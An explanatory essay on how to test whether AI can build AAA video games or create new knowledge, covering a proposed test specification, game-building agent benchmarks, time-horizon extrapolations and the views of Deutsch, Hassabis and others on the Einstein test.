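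Cotra chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she thinks this also makes them disproportionately easy for AI. Her concern applies to every test of this kind. Closing the loopholes in the AAA-game test could also make it easier for AI, since precise rules give developers something to train for. A prompt nobody has seen before reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Quality, judges and deadline

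One way people have tried to make quality measurable is by revenue. Manifold's *By the end of 2025 will there be a mostly AI generated* required a game on sale in an established online store to earn $1 million. A trader cited a figure that 96% of games on Steam earn less than that, so the threshold was demanding. But the rest of the wording was lenient, because a game could qualify if AI generated nearly all the art and people did everything else.

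Another option is to define an AAA game by its price and reviews. Manifold's *Will a major video game released in 2026 have NPC dialogue generated* counts a game as major if it came out on Steam in 2026 and, two months later, costs at least $59.99 and has a "Very Positive" rating. Anyone can check these conditions quickly, but none of them concerns size. A three-hour game with few buyers could qualify if it had the required price and rating.

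Ren and Khoja define AAA quality as the equivalent of "hundreds to thousands of 2020-era person-years of software development". The Last of Us Part II fits this definition, at fewer than 1,200 person-years. But the definition measures only a game's size, and a huge game can be terrible, so a usable threshold needs both size and quality.

Two predictions about xAI show how a test can be too vague or too easy to pass. Musk promised a great game by the end of 2026, as VGC's *Elon Musk says his xAI company will release a 'great AI-generated game'* (2025) also reports. The deadline is clear, but people could disagree about whether the game is "great". The contract in Solflare's *Will xAI release a video game before 2027?* avoids that disagreement by counting almost any "interactive digital experience" that responds to the user, so a browser toy with one button might pass.

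The judges shouldn't work for the developer or have a financial stake in the result, and they should play the game at length. Rieseberg's announcement came with a video of about 72 seconds, which is long enough to show how the game looks but not whether it is still good after fifteen hours. Ideally the judges wouldn't know that an AI had made the game, but this is hard to arrange because anyone who follows the industry knows which big games the studios are working on.

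A test of ability doesn't need a deadline, but a forecast does, because without one it can never be wrong. "By 2029" could mean the beginning or the end of that year, and one trader on the AA question took it to mean the beginning. A trader on Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer* noticed that an AI developed in December 2028 would make the title true, but the question would still resolve as "no". The forecast should also specify which event has to happen by the deadline, because judging a 20-hour game takes weeks.

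### A specimen specification

The following version tests the claim that an AI system can make AAA games on request.

1. Three independent game designers each write a brief of at most 200 words in a genre that existed in 2025. They may not name an existing game, and nobody else sees the briefs before work begins.
2. The developer registers one AI system in advance, including its model, harness and tools, and may not change it until it has delivered all three games.
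3. Once work begins, nobody may guide the system or edit its work. Staff may repair broken hardware. The system may recruit up to 500 ordinary players, who report their experience but don't suggest changes. An outside auditor keeps a complete log.
4. The system may use any engine, software library or font that a studio could license. It may not use game templates or ready-made models, animations, levels or music, and it may not hire people to make them.
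5. Each game may follow the conventions of its genre, but may not reuse code, levels, characters, places or story from an existing game, even under new names.
6. The system has twelve months and $200 million of computing per game at public prices, including the cost of discarded drafts.
7. The system chooses and delivers one version for each brief. The developer announces every attempt beforehand and publishes the failures.
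8. Each game offers at least 20 hours of play without obvious repetition, runs on a current console, and passes the console maker's certification.
9. Thirty judges with no stake in the result, drawn equally from developers, critics and regular players, play each game for at least 20 hours. They do the same with five AAA games that human studios released between 2021 and 2025. An AI's game is acceptable if its median score is at least as high as that of the lowest-scoring human game.
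10. The system passes if at least two of its three games are acceptable.
11. For a forecast, all three games must reach the judges by 23:59 UTC on 31 December of the stated year. The judges then have six months.

The last step in the scoring makes luck much less important. If each game has an independent chance $p$ of being acceptable, the chance of passing is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

An AI that succeeds on 2% of attempts would pass the test about 0.12% of the time, and one that succeeds on 80% of attempts would pass about 90% of the time.

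Most of the numbers are arbitrary. Using 300 words in a brief instead of 200, or 50 judges instead of 30, would not change the test in any important way. The $200 million is the Competition and Markets Authority's rough figure for a human-made game, and there is no deep reason to give an AI the same amount. Twelve months is much less than studios usually take. The 20-hour minimum would exclude the story campaigns of many Call of Duty games, whose players spend most of their time in multiplayer.

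Other choices are debatable. The lowest-scoring human game is a lenient standard, but it would be odd to require an AI to beat the median when half of all AAA games fall below it. The specification allows engines because studios use them. A world model could pass if it ran on an ordinary console. The specification leaves out marketing and popularity, although both are part of what people usually mean by AAA. It also ends at delivery, although Axios points out that a modern AAA game costs millions of dollars to maintain.

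The test needs the secret briefs, the complete log, the ban on hiring people and the single delivery. If any one were missing, a developer could pass with an AI that can't reliably make a AAA game on its own.

The biggest practical problem is the price. Three games could cost $600 million in computing, and each judge would have to play for 160 hours. Perhaps no company would pay for this just to settle an argument. But the same rules would work for Cotra's visual novel, with a budget of a few hundred dollars and a handful of judges who could finish in an afternoon.

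## What AI systems have built, and how far that is from a AAA game

Nobody seems to have run a test as demanding as that specification, but researchers have measured AI systems on much smaller games. Several of the most useful studies appeared in the autumn of 2026.

### Two ways to generate a game

Most of the systems in these studies work roughly as a human developer does. An agent reads a description of the game and writes a plan. It creates the project's files, writes code for the rules and controls, and finds or makes the images, models and sounds. Then it runs the game, checks screenshots and error messages, and fixes problems until it considers the game finished. The result is an ordinary program that a person or another agent can edit later, for example to change the height of a jump.

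A world model has no such files. The player describes a place or supplies a picture, and the model generates an opening image. Many times a second, the model then predicts the next image from the recent ones and the player's key presses. Nothing outside the model records where a door is or how much health the player has left. If the player walks away from a house and comes back, the house looks the same only if the model still has the earlier images and uses them correctly.

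Project Genie, Google's public prototype of a world model, limited each world to 60 seconds. The specification requires at least 20 hours, which is 1,200 times as long. Google has since moved on to Genie 4, but even a much longer limit would not solve the problem of saving a player's progress and restoring it a week later. Kobsik (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt-to-game AI from rough color blocks*, notes that world models deliver only a stream of images, so a developer has nothing to edit or reuse afterwards.

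A model can also generate just one part of a game during play. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Book of Infinity: 1001 Nights, in which a model continues the stories that players tell and words can turn into equipment, while people made the core art. Agents that write code are much closer to producing a complete game, and all the measurements below are of those agents.

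### GameCraft-Bench

*GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang et al., June 2026) is a benchmark of 140 tasks in 15 genres, from platformers to visual novels, all using the free game engine Godot. For each task, an experienced player wrote a description for the agent and a hidden scoring sheet with up to 24 requirements. One description calls for a dark-fantasy tactics game in which a small squad fights a larger force on a grid. A game gets full marks for squad variety only if the squad has at least three types of unit that look different and change the player's tactics. If the units differ only in their labels, it gets half marks at most.

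The agent has two hours, a library of free 2D art and a tool for taking screenshots. It must deliver a complete Godot project together with one to ten traces, which are recordings of mouse and keyboard input that show the game being played. A script launches the game, and if it doesn't start or has no readable trace, the score is zero. Otherwise the script starts a fresh copy for each trace, replays the input and films the screen. GPT-5.5 then looks at two frames per second, from at most 20 seconds of each recording, and grades every requirement between 0 and 1. The grades go into this formula:

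$$\text{Score} = B\,(0.15M + 0.35D + 0.15V + 0.35A)$$

$B$ is 1 if the game passes the launch check and 0 if it fails. $M$ stands for core mechanics (whether the rules and controls work), $D$ for depth of content, $V$ for functional visuals (whether players can see what is going on) and $A$ for art and presentation. Depth and art make up 70% of the score because Luo and colleagues wanted complete small games instead of working prototypes. They ran seven models on all the tasks, each in a coding harness, with these results in per cent:

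| Model | Overall | Mechanics | Depth | Visuals | Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.5 | 55.3 | 39.5 | 42.8 | 36.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.5 | 54.4 | 38.6 | 41.8 | 32.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.7 | 39.8 | 28.1 | 33.7 | 28.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 24.1 | 32.3 | 22.6 | 27.5 | 20.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 18.3 | 25.2 | 17.8 | 21.1 | 14.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 11.0 | 14.3 | 9.9 | 14.9 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

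DeepSeek scored so low largely because it often failed to supply usable traces. The other six did better on mechanics than on depth or art. They could usually get part of the basic action working, such as selecting a unit and moving it, but they didn't build enough of a game around it. Their weaknesses also varied by genre. Opus 4.7 scored 57% on horror games and 34% on card games, where players often couldn't have told from the screen what was happening.

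Luo and colleagues think agents work better when they look at the running game, and they show Kimi K2.6 using screenshots to find misplaced units and missing highlights. That is plausible, but how often the models looked doesn't explain their ranking. GPT-5.5 scored almost nine points higher than Kimi, even though it looked at the screen about twice per task and Kimi looked about 21 times.

The best score, 41.5%, is for small 2D games, so it doesn't show how close AI is to building a AAA game. The benchmark also doesn't measure sound or whether a game is fun. The judge sees at most 200 seconds of play, from moments that the agent selected. That play may start in a prepared battle late in the game, so a game could score well even if nobody could get from its title screen to its ending. The judge's scores also seem a little high. On a small sample of Kimi's games, they averaged 26.0%, while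 people's scores averaged 22.7%.

### OpenGame

Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGame*, tried to improve results by organising the agent's work for it, whereas *GameCraft-Bench*, two months later, left that to the agent. The *OpenGame* agent classifies a request by the game's physics instead of its genre. For example, it treats a game as a platformer if characters fall when there is no ground under them. It then copies a matching project skeleton, writes a design document, generates art and sound, and fills in marked places in the skeleton with code for the game. Finally, it builds and tests the game, repairing errors until it runs. The agent keeps a list of fixes that worked and consults it in later projects. It also extracts reusable parts from finished games, and in this way developed five families of skeleton from a single minimal one.

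Jiang and colleagues tested OpenGame on 150 descriptions of browser games. A program automatically played each finished game and, partly with an AI judge, gave it separate scores out of 100 for whether it ran properly, looked usable, and contained what the description called for. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenGame scored 72.4, 67.2 and 65.1. The same model without an agent framework scored 58.5, 50.8 and 50.3. When OpenGame had to write its scripts from scratch instead of filling in the skeleton, its score for matching the description fell by 11.6 points.

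OpenGame's scores look much better than those on GameCraft-Bench, but its averages include only runs that produced a working page, while GameCraft-Bench gives a zero to any game that doesn't start.

The agent followed descriptions of platformers best (76.8) and of puzzle and menu-based games worst (52.6). Jiang and colleagues suggest that mistakes are harder to detect in puzzles. A character falling through the floor is easy to notice, but an error in tile-matching rules may cause no crash or warning. The result gives some support to the Manifold traders who considered puzzle games the hardest genre.

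Creative Bloq's *This experimental open-source AI turns prompts into playable Marvel, Star Wars* reported developers' doubts about OpenGame. They noted that its games don't save the player's progress or synchronise multiple players. One developer wrote that coding-agent projects run into this problem "around day three". Both features are standard in large commercial games, but a short video wouldn't show that they were missing.

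### Results with newer models

GPT-6 Astra has scored far above 41.5% on GameCraft-Bench, but only on subsets of its tasks. *Recursive Game Creator* (2026) reports 71.3% on 45 tasks, and 77.9% after three rounds of testing and revision in a special harness. *Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development* (2026) reports 54.4% for Astra's first versions of ten games and about 62% after revision. Astra's starting scores in the two papers differ by about 17 points, so the choice of tasks and harness matters a lot. Astra is probably much better than Opus 4.7 at building games, but these figures can't be used to measure the gap.

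*From Code to Playable Systems* (Dong, Wang et al., 2026) offers a fairer comparison because every model did the same 50 tasks under the same time limit. The tasks are split evenly among five engines, including Unity and Unreal Engine, which many professional studios use. The agent receives an empty project with licensed art and a design document that sets the levels and rules, and has one hour to build the game. A hidden program then plays the game with ordinary controls, tries to reach the ending, and restarts the game to check whether saved progress survives. Because agents build their games in very different ways, every game must include an interface that lets the program read facts such as the player's remaining charges.

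Astra averaged 71.4 out of 100, GPT-5.6 Sol 45.3 and Claude Opus 5 41.5. Almost all the projects could be built and opened, but only 16% of runs produced a game that the program could play to the end. The weakest agents built little of the game. Mid-scoring agents built it, but its rules stopped working properly during play. The best agents failed most often when a player restarted the game, moved between its parts or reopened it.

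For comparison, engineers working with coding agents built reference versions of the same games in 6 to 14 hours each, and these versions scored 96.4 on average. Coding agents can therefore make these games if somebody competent directs them, which an autonomous test would not allow.

Time probably isn't the main explanation, although the engineers had far more of it than the agents. About nine in ten of the agents' runs ended before the hour was up, usually because the agent treated its game as finished. No agent spent more than about 13% of its steps playing or viewing the game. When Dong and colleagues gave three models a routine for checking each requirement by playing the game and fixing what failed, the models' scores on 15 hard games rose by 15 to 26 points. They didn't try the routine with Astra.

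Scores also depended heavily on the engine. Claude Opus 5 scored 65.7 in Unity and 21.9 in Godot, so a benchmark that uses a single engine may be a poor guide to a model's general ability to make games. These games are tiny by commercial standards, averaging 2.6 scenes and 14.4 characters and other objects.

In *3D GameDev Arena*, published in November, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) come closer to AAA games than the other studies do. They note that a full AAA release has tens of hours of content, so each task covers only a slice of a popular commercial game, such as a single boss fight based on Monster Hunter or a single track based on a racing game. The agents start with an empty folder and have to find or generate their own 3D models. A typical build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the AI system. The longest run involved 14,407 calls to the AI model and 608 pieces of art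 and other material.

The best of four AI systems, which included GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether the rules of their games worked. People also played pairs of games without knowing which system had made them, and voted for the better one. Astra and Kimi K3 tied on the rules tests, but Astra's score in the vote was more than twice Kimi's, which suggests that a game that works correctly may still be much less enjoyable than another. The vote included no human-made games, so it shows only how the AI systems compare with each other. People also did much of the design, in specifications of 2,500 to 5,100 words.

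Most of the work on a AAA game is changing a project that already exists. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill in Roblox Studio, the editor for games on the Roblox platform. In one of its 84 main tasks, the agent has to make every light in a school start switched on, but the instruction doesn't mention that the lights are in eight separate groups. Claude Fable 5 did best of the 13 models tested, which didn't include Astra. It completed 51.7% of tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding five times out of five was only 39.4%. That unreliability would be a serious problem in a large project, because a bad change can break something that worked before.

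*UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026) reports a related weakness in 21 models on 77 Unity challenges. The models had more trouble putting everything in the right place in a scene than writing code that compiled. Progress is clearer in how much agents build. According to *GameXpert-Bench* (2026), which covers 97 games, Claude Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 mainly by including more of the functions in the brief. Agents still tend to build the required basics before they add optional levels and mechanics. This fits Cotra's view in August that AI could probably make a cheap visual novel but nothing as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*.

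### Demonstrations

The 2026 demonstrations look more impressive than these scores, but they aren't measurements because, like Saltline, each shows only what a system did once.

The most ambitious project was Vesper Bay, an open-world coastal city in the style of Grand Theft Auto VI. According to Playground.ru's *Нейросеть Claude Opus 5 за 24 часа автономной работы создала прототип игры*, an enthusiast gave Claude Opus 5 a basic instruction and left it to work alone for 24 hours. The city has several districts, traffic, pedestrians and weather, and players can walk around, drive cars and navigate with a minimap. But the textures are primitive, some objects float in the air, and cars sometimes take off or get stuck on a flat road. Sceptics thought the graphics were worse than those of games from twenty years ago. Others were more interested that the code for a whole city was still coherent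 after a day's work.

Vesper Bay's creator also published the harness, so other people could measure its reliability by running it twenty times and counting how often it produces a working city.

Other people used Opus 5 to make small games from a single prompt. Kobsik describes a shooter in the style of Call of Duty, a kart racer, a submarine game with its own music, and a version of Minecraft with 15 kinds of landscape. In the shooter, the model wrote code to draw everything, including the textures. One user compared Opus 5's scene of a car on a dirt road with one Claude 4 Opus had made from a similar request a year before. The older model produced flat blocks of colour, while Opus 5 added mud tracks, plants and layered lighting. The difference is easy to see, but the user chose the example, so it can't show the average improvement.

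Vice's *GPT-6 Astra Can Build Video Games Fast, but They Look Awfully Familiar* describes the best-known demonstrations of GPT-6 Astra as imitations of Super Smash Bros., Sonic the Hedgehog and, apparently, The Simpsons: Hit & Run, and as worse than the cheap human-made games in any app store. The specification's rule on originality would exclude these games whatever their quality.

OpenAI's *Playco cut manual fixes 50% prototyping games with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a more ordinary professional use. Playco, a startup, had Astra turn one grey box, a playable layout without finished art, into three prototypes with different themes. Playco reports needing half as many manual fixes as with the previous model. This is a customer's own figure in a promotional story, and people still had to make the remaining fixes.

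### A very large job with a complete specification

AI systems can produce very large amounts of working code. AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, to another programming language in eleven days. The port came to 535,496 lines. By contrast, the two systems whose games people liked best in Bai and colleagues' study typically wrote fewer than 3,000 lines per game.

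But the old version of Bun already determined what the new one had to do, so an agent that was unsure about a detail could run the original and compare. A new game has no original to compare against. Its design document can specify how high a character jumps, but somebody still has to find out whether jumping is fun.

AAA production includes many jobs that resemble the Bun port, such as moving a finished game to another console or fixing faults found during certification. AI could take over much of that work, and save studios a great deal of money, long before it can make a whole game by itself.

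### The distance in working hours

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" at a 50% success rate. It considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

This allows a calculation like the earlier one with Shapiro's figures, but with a newer time horizon and a bigger game. Assume that a AAA game takes 500 people five years, and that each of them works 2,000 hours a year. The total is 5 million hours. The number of doublings from 16 hours to 5 million is

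$$\log_2\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{16} \approx 18.3.$$

At four months per doubling, roughly the recent rate, reaching the project's total of 5 million working hours would take about six years. But the 500 people work at the same time, so the project lasts only 10,000 working hours. Reaching 10,000 hours would take about 9.3 doublings, or just over three years.

These estimates depend much more on the pace of progress than on the size of the team. Assuming a team of 250 people instead of 500 would shorten the six-year estimate by only four months. If each doubling took seven months, the slower of Shapiro's two rates, the six-year estimate would grow to more than ten years and the three-year estimate to more than five.

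The six-year and three-year figures aren't forecasts, because a time horizon doesn't directly measure the ability to make a game. People in a studio divide the 5 million hours of work, and many of the pieces take a few days. Agents could do the same, although something would still have to keep the pieces consistent. They may therefore not need a horizon anywhere near 5 million hours, so both figures could be too long.

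They could also be too short. METR's figure is for a 50% success rate. A publisher spending $200 million on a game would need a higher rate, and the horizon is shorter at higher rates. METR's tasks also come mostly from software work, where it is often possible to check results automatically, unlike in art direction and level design.

Dong and colleagues' results are another reason to doubt extrapolating from hours. Their agents usually stopped early, leaving games that were still broken. More working time would help such an agent only if it also became better at noticing that it hadn't finished.

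Vesper Bay took 24 hours of the AI's running time, but this doesn't show Opus 5 has a time horizon of 24 hours. METR measures time horizons by the hours a person would need, and a model can be much faster or slower than a person at the same task.

### Assets and hits

Strauss Zelnick of Take-Two would probably object that these calculations concern the wrong thing. If AI systems are backward-looking, as he says, they may be able to supply a game's assets, such as models and textures, but not the idea that makes it a hit. He would expect results like the Astra demonstrations, which have borrowed characters and familiar rules.

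Most human-made games aren't hits either, judging by the figure for earnings on Steam. Expensive games from big studios also fail, and nobody concludes that their developers weren't intelligent.

The reply works against Zelnick's objection as an argument about AGI, but not as a point about business. A publisher pays for a AAA game in the hope of a hit, and if AI can make competent games cheaply, many more games will compete for the same players. A distinctive idea may then be worth more.

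His claim that an AI that learns from old data can't make a hit seems too strong. Human designers also learn from old games. An AI that could recruit players, which the specification allows, could use their reactions to improve its design, as studios do. Whether a good new design would count as new knowledge is a separate question.

There is little evidence so far about whether players would choose an AI's game over a professional studio's. Bai and colleagues could gather some with little extra work by asking a studio for a few boss fights and race tracks of the same size and adding them to the blind vote.

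## The case that general intelligence must create knowledge

An AI that met the full specification for the AAA-game test could do what a large studio does. People who think general intelligence must create knowledge would still ask whether it had ever discovered anything for itself. They include the physicist David Deutsch, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, and the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett. The three mean different things by creating knowledge, and Deutsch doubts that any standard test could detect it.

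### Explainers, inventors and scientists

Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that scientists guess at theories and then test them, instead of deriving them from evidence. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he adds that a good explanation is hard to vary. The Greek myth that winter comes because a goddess is grieving for her daughter would work just as well with another goddess or another grief. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons, including Australia's summer in December, and the details of that explanation can't be changed so freely without spoiling it.

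Deutsch holds that general intelligence is the capacity to create explanations and that every ordinary person has it, so meeting his standard doesn't require genius. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an essay by an admirer, applies his view to language models and claims that they only "remix what exists in their training corpus". That is a factual claim about today's systems, and someone could accept everything Deutsch writes about people and still think it false.

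In *Creative blocks*, a 2012 essay in Aeon, Deutsch argues that nobody can specify this capacity the way programmers specify other features of a program. A list of Celsius values and their Fahrenheit equivalents is enough to specify a temperature converter. But a customer who orders a program to produce a new explanation of dark matter can't list the acceptable explanations, because any explanation the customer had already thought of wouldn't be new.

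This shows that nobody can write the answer key in advance, though people may still be able to recognise a good answer afterwards, as the referees of a physics journal try to do. But Deutsch also thinks that output alone can't define an AGI. He wants a theory of how people create explanations. No such theory exists, but with one we could work out which programs can create explanations before anyone runs them.

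Deutsch has accepted one hypothetical case as convincing. According to Telecom Live's *Would that be enough to convince you*, Sam Altman of OpenAI was on stage in Berlin on 24 September 2025 when his host connected Deutsch from Oxford as a surprise. Altman described a future GPT-8 that solves quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, and can explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be enough. His answer is consistent with his doubts about testing, just as a detective can be convinced by a confession that fits the facts without believing in any general test for guilt.

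The system's reasons matter to Deutsch as much as the physics, because he holds that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. But a language model can write a plausible account of its motives whether or not they played any part in the work. A complete record of what the system tried and what its makers told it to do would be better evidence than its own account.

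Hassabis has been more willing to set a benchmark. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes an interview, apparently from January 2025, in which he said that AI systems still lacked the ability to invent their own scientific hypotheses, "not just prove existing ones". heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that he has since said that even solving a famous conjecture isn't enough and that an AGI would have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures. In IISc's *Fireside Chat*, a conversation at the Indian Institute of Science, he attributes this ability to taste, a mixture of intuition and creativity that lets a scientist ask the right question. He thinks taste is probably the hardest part of science for a machine to imitate.

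Unlike Deutsch, Hassabis treats creating knowledge as one requirement among several. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, and he complains that current systems excel at some things and fail at simple ones. But Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he has also said of deriving general relativity, "If that is possible, that would be AGI". This doesn't quite fit his definition, because a system that derived general relativity might still make mistakes in simple arithmetic. It seems more charitable to read him as expecting that a system able to derive general relativity would, in practice, have the other abilities too.

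In a 2025 overview of the field, Bennett compares definitions of intelligence, chooses one based on adapting to circumstances, and describes an AGI as an artificial scientist. A scientist has to decide which experiments are worth the money, learn from a small number of results, and change course when those results are disappointing. Bennett regards the efficient use of data and energy as the current bottleneck, a view close to Chollet's. He would probably be less impressed by a system that found one great theory by trying a trillion bad ones than by a system that found many modest theories using little data and energy.

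### Inventing a game like Go

Hassabis's other example is the game of Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo surprised professional players with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol. The move was original, but people had supplied the board, the rules and the definition of a win. Hassabis wants to know whether an AI could have invented Go.

Inventing a game is much easier than inventing one like Go. In about 2007 a program called Ludi, written by the researcher Cameron Browne, combined rules from existing board games, tested the resulting games by playing against itself, and scored them on dozens of measures of quality. One of them, Yavalath, later went on sale. Players take turns placing pieces on a hexagonal board, and a player wins by making four in a row but loses by making three in a row first. Nobody thought that Ludi was generally intelligent, so the difficulty of the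 test must come from requiring a game "like Go".

Go has short rules and great depth. More than 30 ranks separate a beginner from a master, and players of one rank usually beat those a few ranks below. Testers could measure depth in a new game by training a series of programs to play it. They would add a program to the series whenever it beat the previous one in 75% of games, then count the programs. However, this count wouldn't show whether people would enjoy the game. A contest in reciting the digits of pi would also have many levels of skill, but few people would want to play it for fun.

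Only players can judge a game's appeal, and they need time. Go has been played for more than two thousand years, but a practical test might have to ask club players after one year whether they still preferred the new game to established ones. This test would share some of the AAA-game test's problems, including the need for an outside record of who thought of what. It would be far cheaper, though, and would demand more originality. The AAA specification lets an AI follow the conventions of a genre, whereas a game like Go consists almost entirely of its rules.

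### The shared argument

The three versions have roughly this argument in common:

1. A generally intelligent system can do every basic kind of intellectual work that people do.
2. Creating knowledge is one of those kinds of work.
3. Skill in applying existing knowledge, however great, doesn't add up to creating knowledge.
4. Therefore a system that can only apply existing knowledge isn't generally intelligent.

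The first premise is ambiguous, because "people" could mean every ordinary adult or humanity as a whole, including its geniuses. Deutsch can use the ordinary-adult reading, since he thinks everyone creates explanations. Hassabis needs something closer to the reading that includes geniuses, since hardly anyone could have invented Go or relativity.

Premise 3 is the most controversial. Many AI researchers suspect that discovery is an extreme form of skills that machines already have. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues against this view, using general relativity as a case study. The title refers to a letter in which Einstein described an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, followed by logical deduction. One rival theory, which Zahavy associates with Jürgen Schmidhuber, treats discovery as compression, the search for a short program that reproduces the observations.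 Zahavy replies that Einstein had far too few observations of gravity for this to work. Einstein also couldn't have deduced his axioms, because deductions start from axioms. The remaining possibility is abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis that would explain the facts.

Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly do the deduction if someone gave it Einstein's premises. He thinks such a model is "structurally incapable" of forming those premises, and suggests that physically consistent world models might supply the missing sense of how things behave. His argument by elimination is persuasive about Einstein but much less about language models. Even if discovery needs a third kind of reasoning, only an experiment can show that a particular system can't do it.

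### New to whom, and independent of whom

Knowledge can be new to the system that produces it or new to humanity. The philosopher Margaret Boden calls these psychological and historical creativity. A pupil who works out alone why there are infinitely many primes has created knowledge in the first sense, although Euclid had a proof more than two thousand years ago. A tester can learn more about the mind that did the work from the first kind, and more about its usefulness from the second. The tester can also compare the first kind with a known answer, but there may be nobody who can quickly check a result that is new to humanity.

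"Independent" is harder to define, because a discovery involves at least three choices. Someone chooses the question, someone chooses the method, and someone decides what would count as success. An AI can be independent in one respect and not in the others:

| Achievement | New to | Question chosen by | Method chosen by | Success decided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a conjecture that people posed | Humanity | People | AI | Rules of proof |
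| Deriving relativity from old texts | The system | Usually testers | AI | Comparison with Einstein's theory |
| Inventing a game like Go | Humanity | People, in outline | AI | Players |
| Solving quantum gravity, as Altman described it | Humanity | AI | AI | Physicists and experiments |

Einstein learned from teachers and books which problems physicists cared about, and other physicists judged whether he was right, so a test should not require an AI to be completely independent. A reasonable standard is that nobody who already knew or suspected the answer helped choose the question or the method. Recent mathematical results by AI systems often fail to meet this standard because someone who knew or suspected the answer helped choose the question, even when nobody knew the proof.

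### How the Einstein test works

The Einstein test is meant to meet that standard by checking whether an AI can repeat a past discovery using only earlier knowledge. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed training an AI on all human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea umană* (2026). In another version, the texts stop in about 1901 and the goal is special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. By May, Hassabis was saying that current systems "clearly can't" pass, according to Mentat's *The Einstein test*, which gives the cutoff as 1905.

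The developer has to train a new model from scratch, because later knowledge can't be removed from an existing one, and telling it to behave like a physicist of 1901 only produces an imitation. The developer therefore collects old texts, removes anything written after the cutoff date, and trains the model to predict them. After this first round the model can only continue the text it is given, so a second round trains it to answer questions. The testers then describe the puzzles of the period, perhaps with experimental data, and read the model's answers.

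Hassabis hasn't published a marking scheme, and without one a vague remark about space and time could pass for a discovery. Special relativity starts from two assumptions: the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a steady speed in a straight line, and so is the speed of light in empty space. A short calculation shows what follows. Imagine a clock in which light bounces between two mirrors a distance $L$ apart. At rest, each tick takes $2L/c$, where $c$ is the speed of light. If the clock moves sideways at speed $v$, the light has to travel along a longer, slanted path at the same speed, so each tick takes

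$$T = \frac{2L/c}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}.$$

At 60% of the speed of light, the moving clock takes 1.25 times as long to tick. To pass, a model should state both assumptions, derive this result and the matching one for lengths, and conclude that two people in relative motion can disagree about whether distant events happen at the same time. It should do this without any hint that it needs to question time.

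General relativity asks for much more mathematics but is easier to check with a number. Mercury's orbit turns slowly around the Sun, and after astronomers had allowed for the pull of the other planets, about 43 arcseconds per century remained unexplained. Einstein's theory gives an extra turn on each orbit of

$$\Delta\phi = \frac{6\pi GM}{c^2 a(1-e^2)},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ is the Sun's mass, and $a$ and $e$ are the size and elongation of the orbit. With values that were known in 1911, this comes to about 43 arcseconds per century. A model that reached the formula from its own theory of gravity, without adjusting anything to fit Mercury, would have done something very hard to explain as luck.

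### Attempts with old texts

A hobbyist has already tried a version of the test. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) identifies the trial as Machina Mirabilis. The trial seems to have used GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters trained on English texts from before 1900. There is no sign that the model derived either theory, and its limited general ability makes success very unlikely.

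*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared several such models on two sets of multiple-choice questions from school science. The sets are called ARC but are unrelated to Chollet's puzzles of the same name. Most questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right.

| Model | Texts from | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
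| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1800–1875 | 1.22 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-1900 | Before 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | Before 1931 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of the questions are unfair to the old-text models because they concern things that nobody knew in 1900. Even so, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder set. If a model like this fails to discover relativity, that shows nothing about whether machines can create knowledge, just as a six-year-old's failure wouldn't show that people can't.

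Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM from a corpus of 54 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads. They tested how well it used language and whether it was ignorant of later events, but not whether it could discover physics. Some earlier projects used less text. TimeCapsuleLLM began as a student's project using over 7,000 London books, newspapers and legal documents, according to *College student's "time travel" AI experiment accidentally outputs real 1834 history*. GPT-1914, described in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), learned from 26.5 billion tokens of books published between 1880 and 1914, at an estimated cost of $1,440. It imitated the style of the period better than a modern model did, but made less sense.

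*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest model in the table, which was trained on 260 billion tokens. The paper cites Hassabis's question about general relativity as a reason for making such models. But talkie's training texts run to the end of 1930, so they already include general relativity. The paper suggests later targets, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines, and the 1942 patent behind the photocopier.

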